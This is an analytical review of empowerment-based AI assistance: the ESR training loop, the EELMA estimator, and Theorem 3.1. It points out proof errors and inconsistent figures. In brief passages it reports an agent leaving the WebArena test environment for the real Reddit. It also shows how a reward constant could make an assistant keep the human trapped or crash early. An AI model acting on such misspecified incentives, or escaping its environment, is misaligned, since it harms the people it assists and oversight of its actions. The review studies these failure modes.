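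An observation o might be the text of a web page or a sentence giving the agent's position, and an action a might be "Move Left". A pretrained text encoder turns each into a vector, and a small trainable network compresses that vector to 32 numbers. Two more networks have the same roles as in ESR. One encodes the present observation, with or without the action, and the other encodes the future observation. To include the action, EELMA adds its vector to the observation's.

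Accuracy depended on how much of the text encoder Song and colleagues retrained. They compared four options on a gridworld described in varied English, using root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The error was 0.107 bits with the encoder frozen and 0.056 bits with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Training collapsed when they retrained the last two layers or the whole encoder. Of three encoders with adapters, the smallest had the lowest error, at 0.034 bits, so a larger encoder isn't necessarily better.

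EELMA adds two InfoNCE losses, one with the action and one without, using batches of 256 in which the negative examples come from other trajectories. As in ESR, the estimate is the average difference between the scores with and without the action.

Unlike ESR's losses, these are not symmetrised, so the leftover terms can vary, C₁(o, a) with the observation and action and C₂(o) with the observation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms may not cancel when the number of wrong answers is finite, which leaves a residual bias in the estimate.

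Using more wrong answers would not alone remove this bias, because a one-directional loss leaves these terms undetermined at any batch size. Song and colleagues used batches of 256 and left other batch sizes to future work, so their results don't show how the error depends on the number of wrong answers.

### Comparing EELMA with direct counts

The main test used two games small enough to allow a direct calculation. In the first, an agent moved around a 5×5 grid in one of three scenarios:

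- Boxes that the agent could not move enclosed it.
- The boxes were still immovable but left a route open.
- Boxes enclosed the agent, but it could push them.

The second game was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks between three rods and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks have 81 possible arrangements. Song and colleagues generated 800 trajectories with GPT-4o-mini in the gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi. Both models were far behind the best models by 2026, but this matters little for a test of the estimator.

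The EELMA paper checks EELMA's estimates against a direct calculation. For each state, it counts how often each action led to each future state, turns the counts into probabilities and calculates the mutual information. The rank correlation between the two methods was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that they put the states in the same order. The estimates also made sense. They were very low for the agent trapped by immovable boxes, which could only go back and forth between two squares, and highest for the agent that could push its way out.

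These "ground truth" values are themselves estimates, since they come from a limited number of recorded moves. Counting tends to overstate influence in states with few visits. Suppose the two choices at a junction make no difference and the human has been there only twice, going left once and right once. Half the time, the two visits end in different rooms, and the estimated influence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.347 nats, although the true influence is zero.

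Counting also fails when the same state can be described in different words. To test this, Song and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the observations. "Agent is located at x=2, y=1" and "agent stands at x,y = 2,1" describe the same square, but a program that matches exact text counts them as two states. If a description occurs only once, the program has seen only one action follow it and calculates an influence of zero. A text encoder can map both descriptions to similar vectors.

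All the figures below are in bits. The error is the RMSE relative to counting with the original, fixed wording.

| Method | Gridworld: error | Gridworld: average influence | Hanoi: error | Hanoi: average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording | – | 0.134 | – | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Counting, paraphrased | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
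| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

With fixed wording, EELMA's average estimate is 11% above the counted value in the gridworld and 24% below it in the Tower of Hanoi. Errors in both directions are expected because the estimate is not a bound. In the gridworld, EELMA still works well when the wording is paraphrased, while counting misses almost all of the influence.

The results for the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi are inconsistent. EELMA's average is 0.025 bits, which is 0.270 below the counted value. The RMSE would be at least as large as that difference if it covered the same states with the same weights as the averages, but it is reported as 0.127. The figures must come from different runs or weight the states differently. The paper also describes EELMA as robust to paraphrasing in both games in its main text, but reports in an appendix that the estimates degrade substantially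 in the Tower of Hanoi. The gridworld result is therefore the only clear evidence that the method can handle paraphrases.

### Web browsing and customer service

Song and colleagues also applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, and to τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with software tools. Both environments are too large for direct counting, so the researchers compared the estimates with the agents' average reward for completing tasks. This comparison tests whether influential agents are also successful, so an estimator could fail it even if it measured influence perfectly.

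The WebArena experiment tested four language models on four websites. Task counts are reported for three of the models and range from 105 to 187 per model on each site. Estimated influence and reward were correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites, though each correlation compares only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

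Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the rank correlation was only 0.39. Sixteen unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. None of the simpler measures tested, such as the variety of states visited, had a correlation above 0.16. On τ-bench the rank correlation was 0.71, but from only six combinations of model and task type.

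Some high estimates came from behaviour that didn't help with the task. On the imitation Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 trajectories, often for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached raised its estimated influence. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the smaller models made many different invalid requests and got back many different error messages. The models' actions did affect what they saw next, so the high estimates were not necessarily measurement errors.

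Other results point to measurement error. Retraining the estimator with three random seeds gave values of 0.472, 0.426 and 0.366 bits for GPT-4o-mini on the imitation Reddit. That spread is larger than the gap between GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.421 and o3's average of 0.387. GPT-4o's average of 0.710 was clearly higher than both.

In a version of the shopping administration site where the agent had to find a password and log in, the estimates averaged 0.268 bits for valid login entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True influence can't be negative, even for a single action averaged over its possible outcomes. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited samples or approximation error, and describe the estimate as a lower bound that fell below zero. But the estimate is a difference of two scores, which isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, so the value for valid entries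 could be too high. The gap between valid and invalid entries is still informative, but part of it could come from the leftover terms, which may differ between the two kinds of action.

### What a good rank correlation means for training

A rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 means that the estimator usually puts states in the right order. An assistant that chooses once between leaving a box in place and moving it needs only the right order. A reinforcement-learning assistant adds up rewards over time, so the sizes of the differences between estimates also matter.

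Suppose three situations have true influences of 0, 0.30 and 0.368 nats, and the estimates are 0, 0.01 and 0.368. The estimates are in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. Now suppose the assistant can give the human either two steps in the middle situation or one step in the best one. Ignoring discounting, the true totals are 0.60 and 0.368, so the two steps are better. But the estimated totals are 0.02 and 0.368, so the assistant wrongly chooses the one step.

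Training an assistant on the estimates can also make their errors worse. Song and colleagues measured agents that were not trying to score well on the estimator, whereas an assistant trained on it will steer toward states with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high. Suppose 100 situations give the human the same influence, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The assistant will steer toward the situation with the highest estimate, which will be about 0.125 nats too high on average. ESR has some protection against this because it keeps recording and retraining, so new data from that situation can correct the estimate.

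EELMA's accuracy has been checked only in games small enough for counting, but ESR is meant for environments where counting is impossible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests the estimate indirectly, by training an assistant on it and measuring how much the assistant helps.

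## Training an assistant on the estimate

ESR uses the difference between its two scores as a reward and trains an assistant to maximize it. The estimator and the assistant learn at the same time from the same recordings, so a change in either one alters what the other has to learn, which causes most of the difficulty in training.

### The loop

Training starts with untrained networks and a random policy for the assistant. The program then repeats the loop that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* sets out:

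1. The human and the assistant act together for one trajectory, which goes into the replay buffer.
2. The program draws batches from the buffer and updates φ, φ′ and ψ with the two contrastive losses.
3. It computes a reward for the assistant, r = (φ(s, b, a) − φ′(s, b))·ψ(s+), where s+ is a state from later in the same trajectory.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the assistant's policy to increase the discounted sum of these rewards.

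The training loop does not use the human's own reward. The assistant's reward depends on a later state, so the program can compute it only from the recording, after the pair has finished acting. The assistant chooses its action b without seeing the human's simultaneous action a, so what it learns about b is averaged over the human's choices.

The loop returns only the assistant's policy. The human's actions are inputs to φ but not to the policy, so the trained assistant can work without observing them. The assistant stops learning after training, so it will treat a person with different habits like the human it trained with.

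The reinforcement-learning step is what teaches the assistant to act early, for instance to move the box while the human is still in the corridor. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, b) of the total discounted reward that follows each of the assistant's actions, and repeatedly moves it towards

r + γ · (value of the next state)

Once the program has learned that an open junction is worth 0.368 nats, this update gives the state one step earlier a value of 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331, and the state before that 0.298. Leaving the box in place has a value of zero, so the assistant learns to move it.

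Myers, Ellis and colleagues tested how much this planning matters by setting the discount factor in the Q-learning update to 0, which removes the second term. The resulting greedy assistant takes whichever action makes the human's present action matter most. They report in their appendix that it did far worse than the standard assistant, which used a discount factor of 0.9.

This discount factor is separate from the one that sets how far ahead s+ tends to fall. The greedy assistant can still earn reward for effects far in the future, as long as they come from the human's current action, but it has no reason to prepare for the human's later choices.

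The Q-learning update uses bootstrapping, which the contrastive losses avoid, so overestimating the value of one state also inflates the estimates for every state that leads to it.

### Which algorithm updates the policy

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives soft actor-critic as its reinforcement-learning algorithm in the main text, but its appendix states that all the experiments used soft Q-learning. The paper does not explain the difference, and it refers readers to its released code for the hyperparameters.

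Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic both encourage unpredictable behaviour by adding a bonus to the reward, equal to the entropy of the assistant's policy multiplied by a temperature α. In soft Q-learning, the assistant in state s takes action b with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, b)/α). Soft actor-critic trains a second network, the actor, to approximate that distribution. The actor is useful when actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, because a program cannot list every option. In a grid with a handful of moves, the program can compute the probabilities directly, so the discrepancy matters more for reproducing the experiments than for interpreting them.

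The temperature matters in either case, because influence values are small. Suppose the assistant has two options in the corridor, moving the box (worth 0.298) and leaving it (worth 0). With α = 0.1, it moves the box about 95% of the time. With α = 1, it moves it only about 57% of the time, even though its Q-values are exactly right.

A positive temperature also keeps the assistant from ever settling on one action per state. The gap between influence with and without knowledge of the assistant's action, which the lamp with two switches illustrated, can therefore persist after training.

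### A reward that moves

Unlike the fixed reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function in ESR changes whenever the networks do. The networks start out random, so they may score the blocked junction at 0.2 and the open one at −0.1. The assistant would then first learn to leave the box alone, and have to unlearn this once the scores improve.

Even a harmless change in the scores can disturb the Q-values. Suppose the leftover constant ln(C₂/C₁) drifts upwards by 0.1 during training. Over a long episode with γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values all rise by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 nat, more than three times what moving the box is worth. The updates don't reach every action at once, so an action can temporarily look better than the others merely because the program updated it more recently.

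Agents that learn without a human have the same problem. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) describes a similar loop, Contrastive Successor Features, in which an agent learns a set of skills on its own. The agent draws a random vector to label a skill and acts on it. A contrastive loss then trains a state representation so that each change of state identifies the skill in use, and the reward is computed from that same representation. The algorithm uses a separate target network to compute the next-state term in its updates, which is a common way to stabilize bootstrapping, but the reward still changes because the representation keeps learning.

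Myers, Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much the moving reward slows or destabilises training with ESR. Their closest evidence is a plot of estimated mutual information during training in a 5×5 gridworld, which has 5 obstacles according to the appendix text but 10 according to the figure caption. The estimate soon became positive and stayed positive. They argue in the appendix that the classifier can reward the assistant for empowering the human as long as the estimate is positive.

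That reads too much into the sign of the estimate, which the leftover constant alone can make positive. Training the assistant requires better situations to score higher. The same figure gives some evidence that they do, since the objective is higher for a state from which the human can reach the goal than for one in which obstacles trap them. But this is a single illustration, made with the three-entry vectors.

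### Recordings of an assistant that no longer exists

Effective empowerment depends on the current policies of the human and the assistant, but the replay buffer also holds trajectories from earlier in training, when the assistant behaved differently.

Suppose the human has to commit to left or right while a box still blocks the left-hand room, and the assistant can clear the box a few steps later. If it does, each choice leads to its own room with probability 0.9, as before. If it doesn't, the human always ends up on the right. An early version of the assistant cleared the box in 10% of trials, and the current version always does. If the buffer holds 900 trajectories from the early version and 100 from the current one, the box was cleared in 19% of them. Networks that fit this mixture perfectly would estimate the human's influence at about 0.038 nats. Under the current policy it is 0.368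 nats, nearly ten times as much, so the assistant gets very little reward for clearing the box even though doing so already increases the human's influence.

The error occurs only in states where the assistant's later behaviour matters but the state does not yet record it. Once the box is gone, the grid shows this, so old trajectories that reached the same arrangement are good evidence about what the human can do there.

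Discarding old trajectories sooner would reduce the error but would leave fewer examples for the contrastive losses. None of the published ablations varies the size of the buffer or the age of the data in it.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists being "on-policy" among the method's limitations, meaning that the assistant has to learn by trial and error with the human. This usage is unusual, since the term normally describes algorithms that learn only from data the current policy has produced, which would rule out a replay buffer of old trajectories. Trial and error is a serious limitation with real people, who would have to put up with an assistant that acts randomly at first. Myers, Ellis and colleagues hope that techniques from off-policy evaluation will reduce the number of trials.

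Giving φ and φ′ the assistant's current action as an input removes part of the stale-data problem. The scores for pushing a box in some state then come only from the times old versions of the assistant pushed it there, so they don't depend on how often those versions did so. The scores still depend on what those versions did afterwards.

The ablation that removed the assistant's action from both networks fits this account. In the gridworld, assistants trained without the action as an input learned much less well, especially with many boxes. The paper offers two other explanations: including the action makes it easier to identify the true future state, and it reduces noise in the estimate. All three explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because under each one the assistant's action would explain more when there are more boxes.

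### One future state at a time

The reward uses a single sampled future state, so it is noisy even when the networks are perfect. At the open junction, the reward is either 0.588 or −1.609, with a standard deviation of 0.659, almost twice the average of 0.368. The average over 100 visits would still typically be off by about 0.066.

Because of the noise, an assistant that has just given the human a real choice gets a large negative reward one time in ten, while one that leaves the box in place reliably gets zero. The algorithm has to average over many trials before its estimates correctly favor giving the human a choice.

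A program could replace the single sample with an average over future states from the whole buffer, weighting each one by how likely it is after this moment. The weight is C₁ · exp(score). At the junction with C₁ = 1, after the human goes left, the left-hand room has a weight of 4.5, the right-hand room 0.5 and everywhere else 0. Each room makes up 20% of the data, so the average is

0.2 × 4.5 × 0.588 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−1.609) = 0.368

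and the noise from sampling s+ is gone. The appendix starts from this weighted average and then goes further. It assumes that the vectors ψ(s+) across the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1 in every direction. The average then has a closed form that requires no future states at all:

expected reward = C₁ · exp(½‖φ‖²) · (φ − φ′)·φ

where ‖φ‖ is the length of the vector φ(s, b, a). Under the assumption, the future vectors that follow a given moment form a bell curve centred on φ, which is why φ takes the place of ψ(s+). Myers, Ellis and colleagues suggest this version for cases where the reward is very noisy or the horizon is long. In their own experiments it was less effective than sampling, for which they blame the extra structure that the assumption demands of the representations. They do not report figures for the comparison.

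The estimate might fail because its formula requires every φ vector to have the same length, which nothing in the training enforces. The probabilities of all future states must sum to one, and under the Gaussian assumption this means C₁ · exp(½‖φ‖²) must equal 1 at every moment. When lengths differ, the exponential magnifies the difference. A vector of length 2 has a factor of about 7.4, and one of length 3 has a factor of about 90, so the assistant may learn to favor long vectors instead of influence.

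The assumption also conflicts with itself. It requires a bell curve of spread 1 for the futures that follow each of the human's actions, and another of the same spread for the futures when the action is unknown. But the second distribution is a mixture of the first ones. If going left leads to vectors around +2 and going right to vectors around −2, the mixture has two humps and no single bell curve of spread 1 can match it. If the centres are +0.1 and −0.1, the mismatch is barely noticeable. So the closed form is least reliable where the human's choice makes the most difference, which is where the assistant most needs a good estimate. The weighted average avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a shape.

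### A human who is learning too

The loop takes the human's policy as given, but a real person would change as the assistant changes. If the box is always gone by the time they arrive, they may stop trying both rooms and nearly always go left. That habit lowers their effective empowerment, so the assistant's reward falls even though its behavior is no worse. If the assistant is still learning, it now has less reason to move the box.

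*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allows for such a human in its theory. It describes the assistant's task as finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. But two learners may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. The paper announces experiments in which the human updates their policy alongside the assistant, but it reports no results from them. It notes that real humans may behave differently from its simulated ones.

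*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes the same simplification. Its empowerment-trained assistant shares an environment with the person it helps and a bystander, both simulated with fixed policies. This isolates the effect of the assistant's learning, but the paper acknowledges that real people may adapt if an assistant repeatedly disempowers them.

### When the leftover constant matters

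The leftover constant adds k = ln(C₂/C₁) to every reward in the loop. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, and also in the endless future of the formal objective, where the total rises by k/(1 − γ) whatever the assistant does. An episode of T steps collects

k · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

from the constant, so trouble starts when the assistant can affect T.

Suppose an episode ends when the human reaches a goal, or after 20 steps if they never get there. The assistant can clear the path, in which case the human has 0.3 nats of influence at each step and arrives after four steps. Or it can leave the human trapped with no influence until time runs out. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

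| Assistant's behaviour | k = 0 | k = +0.405 | k = −0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the path (4 steps) | 1.03 | 2.42 | −0.36 |
| Leaves the human trapped (20 steps) | 0 | 3.56 | −3.56 |

With a constant of k = +0.405 (C₂/C₁ = 1.5), the assistant does better by keeping the human trapped. Trapping the human becomes the better option once k exceeds about 0.193, or a ratio of 1.21. The contrastive losses don't limit this ratio, so nothing in the training keeps it below 1.21.

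A negative constant gives the assistant a reason to end the episode sooner. That happens to help when the episode ends at the human's goal, but not when it ends in failure. In the lunar landing game that Du and colleagues used, a crash ends the game, so an assistant with a large enough negative constant would gain by crashing early.

Removing the constant would still leave some incentive to delay, because the entropy bonus also rewards the assistant for each extra step. With six equally likely actions and α = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.18 nats per step, close to the 0.193 at which the preference flips in the example. Influence itself is never negative, so even a perfect estimate can favour delay. If the human wandered for all 20 steps with an influence of 0.15 nats at each, the total would be 1.32, more than the 1.03 for a human who goes straight to the goal.

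Whether any of this arose in the ESR gridworld depends on when its episodes ended. In the original version, Du and colleagues counted the human's steps to the goal and recorded a failure after 1,000 steps, which suggests that a trial stopped once the human arrived. Myers, Ellis and colleagues modified that environment and do not say whether reaching the goal still ends an episode. ESR did learn to help there, so any constant was too small to spoil the training in those runs, though this may not hold for others.

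The simplest safeguard is to run every episode for the same number of steps and compute rewards until the end, with the human staying at the goal after reaching it. If episodes have to end early, the program can estimate C₁ and C₂ from the average of exp(score) over the whole data set and subtract their effect from each reward, repeating the correction as the networks change.

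## Whether more influence means more reward for the human

An assistant trained with ESR learns to increase the human's influence, but the human cares about their own reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects influence to reward with a theorem, which the paper presents as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. One step in the printed proof is wrong, and even where the theorem holds, it guarantees little at long horizons.

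### Theorem 3.1

The theorem assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks the better action more reliably as β grows. If one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, the human picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

For γ close enough to 1, the theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the effective empowerment summed over the trajectory, and e is about 2.718. J is the human's expected total reward, averaged over starting states and all the reward functions the human might have. The theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 γ has to be.

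It makes two further assumptions:

- **Skill coverage.** The human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over states. To draw a reward function, give every state a non-negative number so that the numbers sum to 1, with every such combination equally likely. In a kitchen, the human would be as likely to want an onion left on the counter as a finished soup. The paper notes that other reward distributions would require a correction term favouring the states people want more often.
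- **Ergodicity.** Given enough time, the human can reach every state.

The scale of the rewards is unclear. The proof requires total rewards between 0 and 1, but the printed formula subtracts 1/|S| from the reward at every step, where |S| is the number of states. With two states and γ = 0.99, the average total would be about −49.5, and the inequality could not hold because a square root is never negative. The text describes the rewards as having a mean of zero, which also allows negative totals. The calculations below omit the subtraction so that every total stays between 0 and 1.

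Rearranged, the theorem gives a minimum for the human's average reward:

J ≥ (e/β) · √E

With β = 2, a total influence of 0.04 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.272. Four times as much influence, 0.16 nats, doubles the minimum to 0.544. But the actual reward can fall, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, as the minimum rises. So the theorem doesn't show that an assistant that increases influence also increases reward.

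The guarantee is also weaker for a more reliable human. At β = 10, an influence of 0.16 nats guarantees only that J is at least 0.109. A reliable human responds strongly to even small differences in reward, so their actions can carry a lot of information when their choice has little effect on their reward. Because J is an average over possible reward functions, a particular person may get less than this minimum.

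### The proof

The proof has four steps:

1. **At long horizons, actions predict the future only through the goal they reveal.** Suppose the human moves freely between two rooms for years. Going left today has almost no effect on where they will be next year, but it suggests that they prefer the left-hand room, and someone with that preference will probably be there more often.
2. **The actions carry at least as much information about the reward as about the distant future.** This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that information can't increase as it passes through an intermediate variable. Here the reward is the intermediate variable.
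3. **A noisy human is never completely predictable.** If there are k options with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the human's choice is at least ln k − (β/e)². Knowing the reward can therefore reduce uncertainty about the choice by at most (β/e)².
4. **The bound is then tied to value.** Lemma B.3 multiplies β/e by the expected value of the human's actions before squaring, which gives (β/e · E[Q])². This becomes (β/e · J)² in the theorem.

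The second step works even though the reward causes the actions. It only requires that the actions provide no further information about the future once the reward is known, which is true if the present state's effect on the environment eventually fades.

The entropy bound in the third step is correct, but its printed proof wrongly treats the human as most predictable when one option is worth 1 and the rest 0. With ten options and β = 1, the entropy in that case is 0.073 nats below ln 10, but it is 0.122 nats below when three options are worth 1 and the rest 0. Both gaps are within the limit of 0.135. A different argument gives a slightly stronger limit of β²/8, so the lemma still holds.

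The error is in the fourth step. E[Q] is at most 1, so multiplying by it makes the upper bound smaller, and nothing in the lemma justifies this.

### A test with two actions

A small example, with numbers calculated for this report rather than taken from the paper, shows that this matters. The human chooses once between left and right. Their reward is 1 for left and 0 for right half the time, and the reverse otherwise. With β = 1, they choose the better action with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

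An onlooker who doesn't know the reward has ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the action. Knowing the reward reduces this to 0.582 nats, so the action carries 0.111 nats of information about the reward.

| Quantity | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Actual information about the reward | 0.111 |
| Printed bound, (β/e × 0.731)² | 0.072 |
| Bound from the entropy lemma alone, (β/e)² | 0.135 |
| β times the expected gain over a random action | 0.231 |

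The actual information exceeds the printed bound, so the lemma is false in general. The entropy lemma gives a valid bound, but that bound doesn't involve the human's reward.

The last row is both valid and informative. For a single choice,

I(R; a) ≤ β · E[Q(a) − Q(random action)]

The derivation starts from the log probability of the human's action, which is β · Q(a) minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. That logarithm is at least ln k plus β times the average value of the k options, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. In the example, the average value is 0.5 for a random action and 0.731 for the human's, a gain of 0.231. So if a Boltzmann-rational human's action reveals something about their reward, they must be doing better than chance. This result is closer than the original inequality to what an assistant's designer would want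 to know, though it covers only one choice.

The example shows a flaw in the printed proof but doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes a long horizon and a uniform spread of rewards, and the example has neither. A case with two rewards is still a fair test of the lemma's proof, which never uses the uniform spread.

The proof contains another error for longer sequences. It gives the maximum entropy of K actions as ln(K · |A|), where |A| is the number of actions available at each step. There are |A|^K possible sequences, so the maximum is ln(|A|^K). For ten steps with six actions each, this is 17.9 nats, while the proof's formula gives 4.1.

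The conference proceedings version of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has the same theorem and proof, as does the latest preprint, dated 16 January 2025. Neither contains a correction.

### What happens at long horizons

The theorem may still be true for another reason. Suppose the two rooms are the only states, and the human from the junction can choose again at every step, reaching the chosen room with probability 0.9 each time. As γ approaches 1, each choice affects a smaller share of the future and of the human's total reward. At γ = 0.99, one choice changes the total reward by at most 0.008, so a human with β = 1 chooses almost at random, picking the better room at most 50.2% of the time.

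| γ | Total influence (nats) | Minimum reward from the theorem | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.032 | 0.49 | about 0.5 |
| 0.99 | about 0.0032 | 0.15 | about 0.5 |
| 0.999 | about 0.00032 | 0.05 | about 0.5 |

The inequality holds in every row, but the reward it guarantees shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reward is less than a third of what the human would get by flipping a coin. The guarantee also shrinks to zero in any environment with finitely many states where the human, even acting at random, keeps returning to all of them. Total influence goes to zero while the average reward approaches 1/|S|, so for γ close enough to 1, the inequality holds whether or not the assistant is helpful.

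Permanent choices avoid this because their influence lasts, but then the inequality can fail. At the original junction, where the human stays in whichever room they enter, total influence is 0.368 nats, and its square root is 0.607. With β = 1, the right-hand side can't exceed 1/e, or about 0.368 (it matches the junction's influence only by coincidence).

The ergodicity condition, as printed, requires only that every state be reachable from the starting state, which seems to allow this junction. But the first step of the proof also requires that the human be able to leave a room after entering it, so that the choice eventually stops affecting future states. This stronger condition excludes many of the situations where help matters most, such as when an assistant permanently changes a person's future by stopping them from walking into a room they can't leave.

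ESR's formal guarantee also assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, although much of ESR's appeal is that the method itself doesn't. Someone who looks only four steps ahead can still train an ESR assistant, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help them.

### Influence as the size of a set of futures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also describes influence geometrically. If there are three possible future states, a triangle can represent every distribution over them. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and points inside stand for mixtures. Each action the human can take leads to some distribution of s+, or one point in the triangle. By mixing actions, the human can reach any point in the shape those points enclose, which the paper calls the state marginal polytope.

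At the permanent junction there are only two future states, so the triangle becomes a line. "Go left" is the point that gives the left-hand room a 90% probability, "go right" is the point that gives it 10%, and the polytope is the segment between them. If a box makes both choices lead to the same probabilities, the segment shrinks to a single point. Moving the box away lengthens the segment again, and in this picture the assistant's job is to make the polytope larger.

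Measuring the size takes a notion of distance. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) ln( P(s) / Q(s) )

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under Q. Remark 3.1 in the paper equates the mutual information with the largest divergence between the distribution after any one action and the human's average distribution:

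I(a; s+ | s) = maxₐ D( P(s+ | s, a) ‖ P(s+ | s) )

This is not true in general. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the human takes each action, as *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also states. The junction shows how far apart the average and the maximum can be:

| Human at the junction | Divergence, left | Divergence, right | Average (mutual information) | Largest |
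|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Goes left 95% of the time | 0.007 | 1.46 | 0.080 | 1.46 |

For the second human, going right leads to a very unusual future, so that action's divergence is large. But they rarely go right, so the action adds little to the average. An assistant that maximised the largest divergence would rate this human's situation almost four times as highly as the first human's, even though this human's effective empowerment is less than a quarter of the first human's.

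The two quantities are equal when the human's policy achieves the channel capacity, because every action that such a policy uses has the same divergence and no other action has a larger one. So the equation in Remark 3.1 describes capacity, not the effective empowerment that ESR estimates. The mistake doesn't affect the estimator, which averages the log ratios, but it does affect what "size" means in the geometric picture. The segment at the junction is the same for both humans, but their effective empowerment differs, so "size" has to include how the human spreads their choices over the shape.

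*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the ESR paper, later gave a more careful version. It defines effective empowerment as an average divergence and describes capacity, which it calls potential empowerment, as the radius of the set of reachable futures. It studies a single agent that chooses among skills, or whole ways of behaving, instead of a human who chooses one action at a time. Its example is a hiker on a mountain. Staying on the peak gives the hiker high potential empowerment, because many trails are available from there. Effective empowerment is high when the hiker uses those options by walking down different trails on different occasions.

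### Influence over things that matter

Ji and colleagues describe the relation between empowerment and adapting to new tasks as a longstanding open problem. They prove that in environments with finitely many states, a state's potential empowerment gives a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward function it didn't know in advance. The bound requires an isotropic distribution of rewards, meaning that every direction in the space of possible rewards is equally likely. This assumption plays a similar role to the uniform spread in Theorem 3.1.

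They also prove that the connection breaks without these conditions. If rewards are not isotropic, an empowered state may offer no adaptation. In continuous environments, a state can have unlimited potential empowerment while offering almost no adaptation.

A simple case shows why the spread of rewards matters. Suppose an assistant can connect the human's controls either to a door or to a panel of eight lamps, and the human wants the door open and doesn't care about the lamps. The lamps have 256 patterns, so the panel has a capacity of ln 256 = 5.545 nats, compared with 0.693 for the door. Effective empowerment is also higher for the panel. The human values all the lamp patterns equally, so under the Boltzmann model they choose at random, and the panel scores the full 5.545 nats. With the door connected and β = 1, the human opens it 73% of the time, for a score of 0.582 nats. An assistant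 that maximises influence therefore connects the lamps. Theorem 3.1 excludes this case because it assumes that the human is as likely to care about any lamp pattern as about the door.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, starting with whether people attain their goals. They prove a chain of inequalities that runs from attainment to influence:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

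Goal revelation is the information an onlooker gains about the human's goal by watching what happens. Directed information measures how much the human's actions shape the trajectory, while accounting for the human's reactions to what they see.

Suppose the human at the junction is equally likely to want either room, heads for the one they want, and reaches it 90% of the time. An onlooker who sees only where they end up can guess their goal correctly 90% of the time, and gains 0.368 nats of information about it. Any human who reaches the room they want this reliably must reveal at least that much. So people who can reliably get different things they might want must have influence.

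High influence doesn't guarantee high reward. Suppose someone swaps the junction's exits without the human knowing, so that choosing left leads to the right-hand room with probability 0.9. The human's choices still affect the outcome just as strongly, and an onlooker who knows about the swap can still infer their goal. Influence and goal revelation both stay at 0.368 nats, but the human now reaches the room they want only 10% of the time.

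This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, because a Boltzmann-rational human knows the true value of each action and would adjust to the swap. But it shows how much the theorem depends on people understanding what their actions do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proves a related result about capacity, an inequality between a version of empowerment and a measure of goal attainment for a fully rational person making a single choice. As the person becomes less rational, the attainment measure falls and the inequality stops holding.

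How often the measures disagree depends on the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared attainment, goal revelation and empowerment in randomly generated one-step environments, from which they had excluded irrelevant influence and swapped outcomes. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. This broadly matches the uneven correlations between influence and task reward that Song and colleagues found with EELMA. Researchers therefore have to test in each environment whether an assistant trained on influence raises a human's reward.

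## Results in gridworlds and Overcooked

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests ESR in two environments, a gridworld with movable blocks and the cooking game Overcooked. The score in both is the simulated human's reward. ESR scored highest in every setting except the easiest gridworld, where AvE matched it. But the competing methods were weak, and in Overcooked they rarely beat an assistant that acted at random.

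### The obstacle gridworld

The gridworld comes from Du and colleagues' tests of AvE. A simulated human walks towards a goal square, and the assistant can move the blocks in the human's way one square at a time in any direction.

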